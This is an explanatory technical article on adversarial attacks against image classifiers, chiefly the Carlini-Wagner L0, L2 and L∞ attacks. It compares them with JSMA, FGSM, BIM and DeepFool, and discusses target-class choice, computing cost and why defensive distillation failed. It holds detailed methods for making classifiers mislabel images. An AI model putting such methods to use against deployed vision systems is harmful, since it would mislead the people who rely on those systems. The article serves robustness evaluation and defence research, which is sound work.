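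The paper's algorithm freezes one pixel per round, while the code usually freezes several. The code goes through the allowed pixels from the lowest score upwards and stops once the number frozen in that round reaches 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. It can freeze nine pixels at once when all 784 pixels of an MNIST image are changed, three when 100 are changed, and only one when 11 or fewer are changed. It also stops early after freezing a pixel with a score above 0.01, so it would still freeze one pixel at a time in the four-pixel example. Getting from 784 pixels to 16 takes about 140 rounds at the fastest, compared with 768 under the paper's rule. The drawback is that the code doesn't recalculate the scores within a round, although freezing one pixel may make the next more important.

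With κ = 0, f is flat once the target class leads, so its gradient is zero at a successful image, and a pixel score multiplied by that gradient would also be zero. The code instead uses the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term. It ends each run when the penalty falls below 0.0001. If the penalty is exactly zero by then, the gradient comes entirely from the distance term, and the score no longer measures how strongly the classifier responds to the pixel.

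For colour images, the code adds up a pixel's red, green and blue changes before taking the absolute value, so opposite changes cancel. If red rises by 0.2, blue falls by 0.2 and green stays the same, the pixel scores zero, and the code may freeze it early even if the classifier depends on it.

The loop uses a reduced version of the CW L2 attack. It allows 1,000 iterations for each value of c and stops at the first success, without trying to shrink the distance further. This saves time, and any adversarial example is enough for each round of the loop.

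### Adding pixels or removing them

JSMA, the earlier L0 attack, works in the opposite direction. It starts with no changed pixels and adds them until the label changes. At each step it calculates two numbers for every pair of pixels. α is how fast the target's logit rises as both pixels get brighter, and β is how fast the sum of all the other logits rises. Among pairs with a positive α and a negative β, JSMA picks the one with the largest −α·β and sets both pixels to fully black or white.

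Carlini and Wagner compared CW L0 with two versions of JSMA on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 images they used for CW L2. JSMA-Z calculates its gradients from the logits, and JSMA-F calculates them from the softmax probabilities. Neither had a limit on how many pixels it could change.

| Mean number of pixels changed | CW L0 | JSMA-Z | JSMA-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
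| MNIST, average target | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest target | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, average target | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Every attack in the table had a 100% success rate, except JSMA-Z, which missed 2% of the hardest MNIST targets. In the average case, CW L0 changed 16 pixels on MNIST and JSMA-Z changed 56. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 13 and 58. Compared with the better version of JSMA for each dataset, CW L0 changed about a third as many pixels on MNIST and less than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10.

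Part of the reason is probably that the two attacks choose pixels using different information. JSMA commits to each pair of pixels using gradients at an image that the network doesn't yet assign to the target class, and later steps can make that pair unnecessary. CW L0 starts from a complete adversarial example, in which the pixel changes jointly cause the misclassification, and discards the changes that contribute least.

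An experiment with blank images makes JSMA's surplus pixels visible. Papernot's group had started from an empty image and used JSMA to make a network recognise each digit in turn. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, a person could clearly see the digit in the result. Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their own attacks, and none of the digits were recognisable. (A completely black image needed no change to count as a 1, and a completely white one was already an 8.)

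The difference is greatest on ImageNet, where each image has 268,203 colour values and JSMA would have to search around 70 billion pairs of them at every step. JSMA could not run at that size, and dropping the search over pairs sharply reduced its success rate. CW L0 succeeded on every image, changing an average of 48 pixels for the easiest target, 410 for an average one and 5,200 for the hardest. The images have 89,401 pixels, so 410 is less than 0.5% of them, compared with 2% for the 16 pixels changed on MNIST.

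Xu and colleagues tested CW L0 and JSMA on other networks, using 100 images per dataset and targeting the next class, the one whose label number follows the true label. On CIFAR-10, CW L0 changed 1.9% of the pixels and JSMA 7.9%, a gap similar to Carlini and Wagner's. On MNIST, both changed 4.7%, but JSMA succeeded on only 71% of the images and CW L0 on all of them. The equal averages probably make JSMA look better than it is, because its average most likely leaves out the harder images, on which it failed, and because the network classified the CW L0 examples with much higher confidence, which usually takes a larger change.

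### Why the largest change is hard to shrink

L∞ does have a useful gradient, but only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose an attack minimises ‖δ‖∞ + c·f and has so far changed pixel A by 0.50 and pixel B by 0.49. The distance is 0.50, and B has no effect on it. Now suppose that at each step the f term increases both changes by 0.01, while the distance term reduces the largest one by 0.02:

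| Step | Change to A | Change to B | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Carlini and Wagner first tried an objective that included the L∞ distance directly, and it gave very poor results. The distance term penalizes only the largest pixel change at each step, so the other changes are free to grow. When two pixels are nearly tied for the largest change, they keep swapping places and the distance does not fall. The problem is worse when hundreds of pixels have changes close to the maximum.

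### Lowering the limit

CW L∞ replaces the distance with a penalty on every change larger than a limit τ:

minimise  c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, both pixels in the example are over the limit, so the penalty reduces both changes by 0.02 per step, while f adds back 0.01. After one step, A falls to 0.49 and B to 0.48, and they keep falling until they reach τ, below which the penalty is zero.

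The limit τ starts at 1, which allows any change. If the attack finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from that example. It stops when a run fails and keeps the adversarial example from the last successful run.

The paper prints this penalty without the absolute value, as max(δᵢ − τ, 0). As printed, it would penalise only pixels that become brighter. A pixel darkened by 0.5 has δᵢ = −0.5, which is below any positive τ, so the attack could darken pixels without penalty. This is almost certainly a misprint. Three implementations take the absolute value: *carlini.py* (Carlini, 2016), a modified copy of the original L∞ code; *attack_cw.py*, written for the attack library Foolbox and based on Carlini's code; and the version by Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*.

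The average L∞ distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.013. Multiplying τ by 0.9 each round takes about 41 rounds to lower it from 1 to that value. Most of the early rounds would be wasted, because the largest change in the first adversarial example is usually well below τ. *attack_cw.py* and Villalba's version both skip those rounds by lowering τ to the largest change in the image after a success, then multiplying by 0.9. If the first success has a largest change of 0.05, τ drops straight from 1 to 0.045, and another 12 reductions bring it to about 0.013. The shortcut probably comes from Carlini's code, since both versions use it and one of them is based on that code.

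Both also stop once τ is down to 1/256, just under one brightness level.

In other respects the versions differ enough to affect results. In the paper, a round succeeds only if every change is below τ, but *attack_cw.py* and Villalba's version check only whether the network makes the required mistake. They can therefore keep lowering τ even when the changes haven't shrunk. Foolbox limits the effect of this by keeping a record of the closest adversarial example so far. Villalba's version returns the most recent one, even if an earlier one was closer. The modified copy in *carlini.py* has no τ loop and uses a single limit of 0.3, so it is a fixed-budget attack. Results reported for "CW L∞" could come from any of these versions.

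### Doubling the constant

CW L0 and CW L∞ search for the trade-off constant c more simply than CW L2 does. They start with a very small value and double it until the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner suggest starting at 10⁻⁴ and giving up at 10¹⁰, which allows 47 attempts. Carlini's L0 code starts c at 0.001 and stops at two million, which allows 31 attempts.

In the earlier linear classifier example, where the threshold for c was 0.333, doubling c from 0.001 fails at 0.256 and succeeds at 0.512, which is 54% above the threshold. The binary search in CW L2 got within 6%. The larger error is acceptable in CW L0 because the attack uses each L2 solution mainly to decide which pixels to freeze, and the exact L2 distance is not part of its result.

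In principle, c matters even less for CW L∞. If there is an adversarial example with every change below τ, both terms of the objective are zero there, whatever the value of c. A poor c can still make gradient descent miss that example, because c sets the weight of f relative to the penalty on changes above τ. The scale of c also depends on the implementation. Villalba's version averages the penalty over all pixel values instead of summing it, so for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a c of 0.001 in that code has the same effect as a c of about 3 in the paper's formula.

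In the L0 code, c carries over from one round to the next and by default never decreases, so the doubling happens mostly in the first and last rounds. The last round has to fail, which it does only after trying every remaining value of c. If c was 0.512 at the last success, the last round takes 22 more attempts of 1,000 iterations each to confirm that too few pixels remain in the allowed set.

### What the changes look like

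Xu and colleagues measured the changes made by each attack under all three distances. These are their averages for CIFAR-10 with the next-class target:

| Attack | Pixels changed | Largest change | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW L∞ | 99.0% | 0.012 | 0.446 |
| CW L2 | 76.8% | 0.034 | 0.288 |
| CW L0 | 1.9% | 0.650 | 2.103 |

Each attack makes the smallest change as measured by its own distance. CW L∞ changes almost every pixel, but by no more than about three brightness levels out of 255. Its changes are fairly even, since an L2 distance of 0.446 spread over 3,072 values corresponds to a typical change of two levels, not far below the maximum. CW L2 is less even, with a typical change of 1.3 levels and a maximum of almost nine. CW L0 changes only about 20 pixels, but it changes some of their colour values by as much as 166 levels.

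CW L2 leaves almost a quarter of the pixels unchanged, even though its objective does not push small changes to zero. This is probably because rounding to whole brightness levels erases the smallest changes. The ImageNet results fit this explanation, since CW L2's changes are fainter there and only 32% of the pixels differ.

All these distances are probably larger than the minimum. The network gave the target class an average probability of about 98% for each of the three attacks. With κ = 0, that probability could hardly be above 50%, so Xu and colleagues must have set κ higher to get more confident misclassifications, which require larger changes. The distances are therefore a poor measure of the network's robustness, but the differences between the attacks are far too large to be a side effect of the confidence setting.

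How a change is spread over the pixels also determines which kinds of image processing remove it. Xu and colleagues applied two simple filters to adversarial examples made without taking the filters into account. A 2×2 median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, restored the correct label on 88% of the CW L0 examples, 87% for CW L2 and 84% for CW L∞. Reducing each colour from 256 levels to 16 restored 84% of the CW L2 examples and 69% of the CW L∞ ones, but only 7% for CW L0. Using fewer levels can remove a change of a few levels, but a pixel that has changed by 166 levels still stands out. The median filter removes such a pixel because its neighbours are normal.

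The faintest changes in Carlini and Wagner's tests were on ImageNet. They write that CW L∞ can give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level. Their averages support this for the easiest targets, where the L∞ distance was 0.004, or one level. The distance was 0.006 (about 1.5 levels) for an average target and 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) for the hardest, which is still too faint to see but more than a change to the lowest bit.

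### Which attacker each distance describes

An L0 limit models an attacker who can set a few pixels to any value but can't change the rest, such as someone who has tampered with individual elements of a camera's sensor. The limit doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so it poorly models a sticker on a road sign, which covers one connected patch.

L∞ suits an attacker who can edit the whole image but must keep every pixel within a fixed tolerance, perhaps because a check compares each value in the file with the original. L2 is harder to match to a real attacker. It limits the total squared change across the image, so a larger change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. The closest practical case may be someone who adds a signal of limited total energy to an image.

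Researchers have disagreed about which distance to use. Papernot's group argued for L0 and Goodfellow's for L∞, while Carlini and Wagner did not choose one and built attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. Their MNIST images illustrate how poorly all three distances match human perception. The L0 attack's changes were visible even though it altered the fewest pixels. Almost all the digits altered by the L2 attack were indistinguishable from the originals, and so were most of those altered by the L∞ attack. Visibility also depended on the digits involved, and turning a 7 into a 6 left noticeable traces with all three attacks.

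In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, written five years after the paper's publication, Carlini (2022) credits the paper with helping to make these distances standard, and regrets that it did not do more to encourage work on better ones. He adds that an attacker often has no need to stay close to an original image, and may be free to make very large changes or submit an entirely new image. Researchers limit the distance because the limit makes the attacker's task harder, and an attack that succeeds under it would also succeed without it.

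## Choice of target class and computing time per image

Each of the three attacks takes a target class as input, so the user has to choose one for every image. This choice affects the size of the perturbations, the success rate and the running time, but papers often describe it with a single ambiguous word.

### Ways to choose a target

Take a handwritten 9 that a network classifies correctly, with these made-up logits:

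| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −1 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | −6 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

For an image of a 9, a random target is any of the digits 0 to 8, with equal probability. The next-class target is 0, because the numbering wraps round after 9. The most-likely target is the wrong class with the highest logit, which is 4 in this example, and the least-likely target is the wrong class with the lowest logit, which is 6. Each rule requires one attack per image.

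Carlini and Wagner call a random target the average case. They also report a best case and a worst case, for which they attack every wrong class and keep the one that needed the smallest change (best case) or the largest (worst case). On MNIST and CIFAR-10 this means nine attacks per image. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. Elsewhere in robustness research, "worst case" usually means the most damaging change an attacker could find, which is closer to Carlini and Wagner's best case.

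An image that the network already misclassifies has a best-case distance of zero. Carlini and Wagner removed such images on ImageNet but apparently not on CIFAR-10, where their network was 80% accurate. Their best-case average on CIFAR-10 was 0.17. If about a fifth of the distances in that average are zeros, the average for correctly classified images is about 0.21.

ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, too many to attack one by one, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 at random. The sample has only a 10% chance of including the easiest class, and the easiest class in the sample is on average about the tenth easiest of the 999. The ImageNet best-case distances are therefore somewhat too large, and the worst-case distances too small. The results table labels the best-case and worst-case columns "Untargeted" and "Least Likely", although the text describes them as the easiest and hardest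 of the 100 sampled classes. The least likely class, which is the one the classifier scores lowest, is often hard to reach but isn't necessarily the hardest.

### "Next" does not mean runner-up

Xu and colleagues report results for a target they call "Next", defined as t = L + 1 mod #classes, where L is the number of the true class. The name is easy to misread as the class with the second-highest score. For the 9 above, "Next" is 0, but the class with the second-highest score is 4. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), an earlier note by the same group, uses the same rule, as do Carlini and Wagner in their opening illustration.

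Studies that use the same code can still choose different target classes. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) built the tests in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* on the public code of Xu's group, but they use a target called "most", defined as the highest-scoring wrong class. This class has the second-highest score whenever the network classifies the original image correctly.

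Anyone can reproduce the next-class rule's targets without knowing a random seed or the network's scores. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are in alphabetical order, the rule is about as arbitrary as a random choice. For example, the target for a cat is "deer" and the target for a dog is "frog". On ImageNet the rule is less arbitrary, because related classes tend to have neighbouring numbers and more than a hundred dog breeds are in one block. The next class after "beagle" is "bloodhound", which is probably an easier target than most of the other 998 classes.

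### From targeted to untargeted attacks

Attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image gives an untargeted attack, but this is slow. Carlini and Wagner describe a dedicated untargeted attack as faster but often less accurate.

To make CW L2 untargeted, only the penalty has to change, to the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. One run then replaces the nine targeted runs needed with 10 classes, or the 999 needed with 1,000. Accuracy is lost because the wrong class with the highest logit may not be the one with the nearest boundary. Suppose class A's logit trails the true class's by 1.0 and class B's trails it by 1.5. Moving the image straight towards A closes A's gap by 1 per unit of distance, moving it towards B closes B's gap by 3 per unit, and neither move affects the other class's gap. The boundary with A is then at distance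 1.0 and the boundary with B at 0.5.

The untargeted penalty depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class, which is A throughout, so gradient descent moves toward A and finds an adversarial example at distance 1.0. Attacking each class separately finds one for the other class at distance 0.5. Targeting the most likely wrong class would also have meant targeting A, so that strategy can miss the nearest class for the same reason.

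An attack can try a handful of plausible classes as a compromise. APGDₜ, one of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested, does this and keeps the best result. DeepFool has a similar problem on ImageNet because it compares the distances to all the other classes before each step. This takes a lot of computing time in studies of many images, such as *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features*.

The experiments in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) compared only the ten classes with the highest logits instead of all 1,000, which cut DeepFool's computing time a hundredfold.

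Researchers who claim that a defence works should report untargeted results, because any wrong label counts as a failure. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve, so researchers have more reason to report them when claiming that an attack is strong.

### What the target does to the distance

Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, for the network Inception v3, vary enormously with the target:

| Mean distance on ImageNet | Untargeted | Random target | Least-likely target |
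|---|---|---|---|
| CW L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| CW L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| CW L0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

From the first column to the last, the distance grows by a factor of 7 for CW L2, 2.5 for CW L∞ and 108 for CW L0. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the hardest target required only two to three times as much change as the easiest under L2, and about four times as many changed pixels under L0. These datasets have only nine wrong classes for each image, so the easiest and hardest targets are closer together.

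The L0 distance grows fastest, probably because the attack uses the most influential pixels first. In a linear classifier, closing a logit margin three times as large requires three times the L2 or L∞ distance, but it usually requires changing more than three times as many pixels, because each additional pixel has less influence than those already changed.

The target matters even more for attacks that need less computation. In the same tests, FGSM succeeded on every ImageNet image when any wrong label would do, on 2% with a random target and on none with the least-likely target. BIM succeeded on 98% with the least-likely target, but only because Carlini and Wagner searched for a large enough ε. Wei and colleagues ran targeted BIM with a fixed limit of 0.004, and it reached the most-likely class on all 100 images and the least-likely class on 53.

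Wei's results can be combined with Xu's to compare three targets on one network. Both groups attacked MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, using the first 100 images it classified correctly. Wei and colleagues call their distance a root mean square deviation, but for FGSM and BIM it equals the square root of Xu's L2 distance to three decimal places (√3.009 = 1.735 and √1.406 = 1.186). The images were therefore almost certainly the same. Squaring Wei's figures for the most-likely target puts them on Xu's scale:

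| Mean L2 distance, MobileNet | Most-likely (Wei) | Next-class (Xu) | Least-likely (Xu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW L2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| CW L∞ | 0.92 | 1.31 | 1.91 |
| CW L0 | 4.79 | 6.83 | 9.08 |

Wei's least-likely figures, once squared, are within 2% of Xu's, so the settings must have been very similar too. The next-class figure falls between the other two for CW L∞ and CW L0. For CW L2 it is slightly below the most-likely figure, but the comparison is uneven because the next-class attack succeeded on only 90 of the 100 images. If the average excludes the failures, it excludes the harder images. The most-likely attack also produced more confident misclassifications (91% against 76%), which require a larger change.

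The choice of target also affects how well a defence appears to work, and testing a filter only against least-likely targets overstates its effectiveness. When Wei and colleagues reduced each colour to 16 levels, the network recovered the correct label on 82% of the CW L2 examples with a least-likely target but only 47% of those with a most-likely target. For CW L∞ the figures were 76% and 31%. They suggest that the larger changes needed for a least-likely target are easier to filter out. Another possible reason is that the most-likely class often resembles the true one, so even a small remaining change is enough to keep the wrong label.

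### Seconds per image

Xu and colleagues published one of the few side-by-side timings of these attacks. They attacked a seven-layer network on MNIST (99.4% accurate), a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 (94.8%) and MobileNet on ImageNet (68.4%), using 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. They ran the attacks on a desktop PC with one GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. They used the original authors' code for the CW attacks and DeepFool, and CleverHans for FGSM, BIM and JSMA.

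Xu's group tuned each attack to produce confident misclassifications where possible, because the defence they were testing would otherwise have rejected the results too easily. They probably used a confidence parameter κ of about 5 on ImageNet, since their figures agree with those of Wei and colleagues, who used that value. They also rounded every image to whole brightness levels before checking whether the attack had succeeded.

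The table lists the average time per image and the success rate:

| Attack and target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 0.002 s, 46% | 0.02 s, 85% | 0.02 s, 99% |
| BIM, untargeted | 0.01 s, 91% | 0.2 s, 92% | 0.2 s, 100% |
| DeepFool, untargeted | not reported | 0.4 s, 98% | 60.2 s, 89% |
| JSMA, next-class | 0.8 s, 71% | 8.4 s, 100% | out of memory |
| JSMA, least-likely | 1.0 s, 48% | 13.6 s, 98% | out of memory |
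| CW L2, next-class | 0.3 s, 99% | 10.4 s, 100% | 20.6 s, 90% |
| CW L2, least-likely | 0.4 s, 100% | 12.0 s, 100% | 29.1 s, 97% |
| CW L∞, next-class | 51.2 s, 100% | 225 s, 100% | 211 s, 99% |
| CW L∞, least-likely | 50.0 s, 100% | 225 s, 100% | 269 s, 99% |
| CW L0, next-class | 68.8 s, 100% | 367 s, 100% | 608 s, 100% |
| CW L0, least-likely | 74.5 s, 100% | 426 s, 100% | 979 s, 100% |

The success rates aren't directly comparable because FGSM, BIM and DeepFool succeed with any wrong label, while JSMA and the CW attacks have to produce the chosen one. FGSM and BIM also had a fixed limit on the change to the image (0.008 for BIM on CIFAR-10, for example), and a higher limit would have raised their rates.

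DeepFool took 150 times as long on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10 because it has to consider many more classes. CW L2 took only twice as long because it deals with one target at a time. Attacking every class to get an untargeted result would lose that advantage, because 999 targets at 20.6 seconds each take 5.7 hours per image.

Harder targets usually take longer, but how much longer varies widely by attack. Wei and colleagues measured 13.2 seconds for CW L2 with a most-likely target and 23.1 with a least-likely one. The times were 74.7 and 237.8 seconds for CW L∞, and 663 and 795 seconds for CW L0. Their graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti, was somewhat faster than Xu's, so the two sets of times are only roughly comparable. Still, the difference between 74.7 seconds for their most-likely target and 211 for Xu's next-class target is too large to be due to the card alone.

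### Where the time goes

Computing gradients takes up almost all of these attacks' computing time. FGSM computes one gradient per image. BIM computes one per step, and in Xu's tests it took ten times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CW L2 computes up to 9,000 with nine search steps of 1,000 iterations each, or up to 90,000 with the default settings in Carlini's code.

At FGSM's pace of 0.02 seconds per gradient, 9,000 gradients would take three minutes, but CW L2 took 10.4 seconds on CIFAR-10. FGSM's time probably includes fixed overhead, and CW L2 may have stopped some searches early, but much of the difference comes from parallel computing. Carlini and Wagner wrote their L2 code to attack hundreds of images at once on a graphics card, which they say makes it 10 to 100 times faster. They did not do this for CW L0 or CW L∞.

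Those two attacks show how long the same sort of search takes when images are processed one at a time. At 0.02 seconds per gradient, the 225 seconds for CW L∞ on CIFAR-10 is enough time for about 11,000 gradients, and the 367 seconds for CW L0 is enough for about 18,000. These totals are plausible, since CW L∞ without shortcuts needs about 42 rounds here, which leaves about 270 gradients for each. The final, failed round of CW L0 alone can take around 20,000 iterations, so confirming that no smaller set of pixels works may take longer than finding the set.

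According to Carlini and Wagner, CW L∞ is about as fast as CW L2 from a single starting point, and CW L0 is about equally fast on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In Xu's tests, CW L∞ with a next-class target was 170 times slower than CW L2 on MNIST, 22 times slower on CIFAR-10 and 10 times slower on ImageNet. The gap is widest for the smallest images. Parallel computing would produce this pattern, because a graphics card can process more small images at once.

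Carlini and Wagner published no exact timings, arguing that an unfair comparison would be worse than none, but they gave rough ratios. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than BIM. CW L0 was 2 to 10 times slower than their own faster version of JSMA. Xu's group reported a much larger gap on CIFAR-10, where CW L∞ was more than 1,000 times slower than BIM. One likely reason is that Carlini and Wagner ran BIM repeatedly to find the smallest successful ε, while Xu's group ran it once.

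Carlini and Wagner also say that no attack took longer than a few minutes on any image, but others had slower runs. In Xu's tests, CW L0 took 16 minutes for a least-likely target on ImageNet. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) gives about 5 minutes per ImageNet image for CW L2 and 40 minutes for CW L∞. An attacker who needs one image can easily wait that long, but these times are impractical for testing a defence on thousands of images.

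### The cost of a full evaluation

Running each CW attack with both of Xu's targets takes six runs per image. On CIFAR-10 the times add up as follows:

10.4 + 12.0 + 225 + 225 + 367 + 426 ≈ 1,265 seconds

That is 21 minutes per image on one GTX 1080. The same sum for the other datasets gives:

| Six CW runs | Per image | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 245 s | 6.8 hours | 2.8 days |
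| CIFAR-10 | 1,265 s | 35 hours | 14.6 days |
| ImageNet | 2,117 s | 59 hours | 24.5 days |

Running all three attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take almost five months. CW L2 accounts for less than 2% of that time, and its two runs would take about six hours on 1,000 images. An evaluator short of time can therefore run CW L2 on a large sample and the L0 and L∞ attacks on a small one.

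In their 2017 note, Xu's group used 1,000 images per dataset and ran a targeted and an untargeted version of each attack. They cut CW L2 from 10,000 iterations to 1,000 to match CW L∞ and CW L0, which still took around two minutes per image. If each run took two minutes per image, the targeted and untargeted runs of CW L∞ and CW L0 would have taken about 11 days of computing across the two datasets. For the larger networks in the later paper, the group cut the number of images to 100.

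Attacking every class takes far longer. Finding the best and worst cases on CIFAR-10 means running each attack on nine targets, which would take about an hour and a half per image in total at Xu's next-class speeds. On ImageNet, CW L0 with 100 sampled targets would take 17 hours per image. At that rate, the 1,000 ImageNet images in Carlini and Wagner's evaluation would take nearly two years on Xu's machine, so they presumably had much more hardware or a faster set-up.

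The computing time also limits the use of these attacks in adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data and has to generate new ones as the network changes. One pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take six days with CW L2, even in parallel, and less than three hours with BIM.

Testing only 100 images leaves considerable sampling error. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 images it would be 47% to 53%. The interval for CW L2's 90% success rate on ImageNet is about 83% to 94%. Even if an attack succeeds on all 100 images, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, compared with 0.3% if it succeeds on all of 1,000 images.

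These intervals are too wide for comparing attacks, because all the attacks were tested on the same images and an unusually easy sample would have helped them all. They also understate the uncertainty in one respect, because they assume a random sample, whereas Xu's group used the first 100 images that each network classified correctly. A sample of 100 is large enough to distinguish 46% from 100%, but too small to show whether a defence has gained three percentage points.

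### Counting passes instead of seconds

An attack's running time in seconds depends on the graphics card, the network, the code and the number of images processed at once. Cinà and colleagues therefore also count the forward passes, which compute the logits, and the backward passes, which compute the gradient. They stop each attack after a total of 2,000 passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

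Counting iterations is not enough to measure an attack's computation, because the work per iteration varies. Some attacks restart several times or run a search inside each step. One library's version of CW L2 computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, so it needs two backward passes where one would do. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, 1,524 of its 2,000 passes were backward passes.

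The limit is tight for CW L2, whose original defaults allow up to 180,000 passes. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten both the search for c and the individual runs to stay within the limit.

Their results also show that a time in seconds means little by itself. The same CW L2 code made 1,998 passes on each of two CIFAR-10 networks, but took 261.5 seconds on one and 38.7 on the other. However, slow code may not show up in a count of passes. On one defended network, one library's version of CW L∞ made 1,188 passes in 37 seconds, while another's made about two-thirds more (1,969) in 1,894 seconds.

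These times are evidently for a batch of 128 images, since other attacks of similar length took about 10 seconds when Cinà and colleagues ran them on a single image. CW L2 therefore needed about 2 seconds per image on the slower of the two networks, compared with 10.4 seconds in Xu's tests. The network, the code and the number of steps all differ, so the difference does not measure progress in hardware. The graphics card was an NVIDIA V100, a 2017 model. Per-image times for CW L2 on newer cards are hard to find.

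Some recent studies save computing time by fixing c instead of searching for it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets c to 5 and κ to 10 and runs 200 iterations, compared with 9,000 for a search with nine steps of 1,000 iterations each. Its main experiments, covering 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack, took about 70 hours in total. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini advises at least 1,000 iterations for any iterative attack and warns that using only 10 or 100 takes much more care. Because the right c differs from image to image, distances found with a fixed c are also a poor measure of how close the nearest adversarial example is.

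## Why defensive distillation failed against these attacks

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks, by training a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence. It relies on a constant called the temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

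Ordinary networks use T = 1. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together, and a lower T pushes the largest one towards 1. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same T and record its probabilities, called soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the same T.
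4. Set T to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The soft label for a badly written 7 might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to prevent overconfident predictions and to make the network's output less sensitive to small changes in each image. They proved that a higher T shrinks the gradient of the probabilities if the logits stay the same, but training adjusts the logits to the temperature. For step 4, where T returns to 1, they had only an intuition that the lower sensitivity would remain "encoded in the weights".

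### Logits a hundred times larger

Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. When the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network needs logits 100 times as large to reach the same probabilities. Here is a made-up example with three classes:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, logits | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Ordinary network, probabilities at T = 1 | 0.991 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
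| Distilled network, logits | 500 | 0 | −100 |
| Distilled network, probabilities at T = 100 | 0.991 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Distilled network, probabilities at T = 1 | almost 1 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | about 10⁻²⁶¹ |
| The same, stored as 32-bit numbers | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short paper that preceded their three attacks, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this growth on MNIST. The mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, 83 times as large. These figures may be averages per logit instead, which would not change the ratio. If the absolute values of ten logits summed to only 5.8, the top probability could not exceed 97%, but Papernot and colleagues put the confidence of their MNIST networks near 99%.

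A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, and its smallest positive value at full precision is about 10⁻³⁸. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate that the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others combined by about 16.6. The other probabilities stay above zero until the lead reaches about 88. In the example, the distilled network's lead is 500.

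A softmax in this state is saturated, so its gradient gives an attack no information about how to change the image. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that the derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). For class B, this is 0.0066 in the ordinary network and exactly 0 in the distilled one. In the distilled network, the gradient of that probability with respect to the pixels is therefore also zero, however close the image is to the class boundary.

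Papernot and colleagues had measured this effect and took it as a sign that distillation had succeeded in smoothing the network. At T = 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 images without distillation. However, they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, where any value below 10⁻⁴⁰ is either zero or has only a few digits of precision. Such tiny gradients are also not evidence that the class boundaries moved, because rescaling the logits leaves every adversarial example where it was.

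### How the older attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of L-BFGS to its cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero, so the optimiser makes no progress. They give two repairs: replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin, or dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which undoes step 4.

DeepFool fails for the same reason. It estimates the distance to a class boundary by dividing a difference between two outputs by the length of its gradient, and it can't do this when the gradient is zero.

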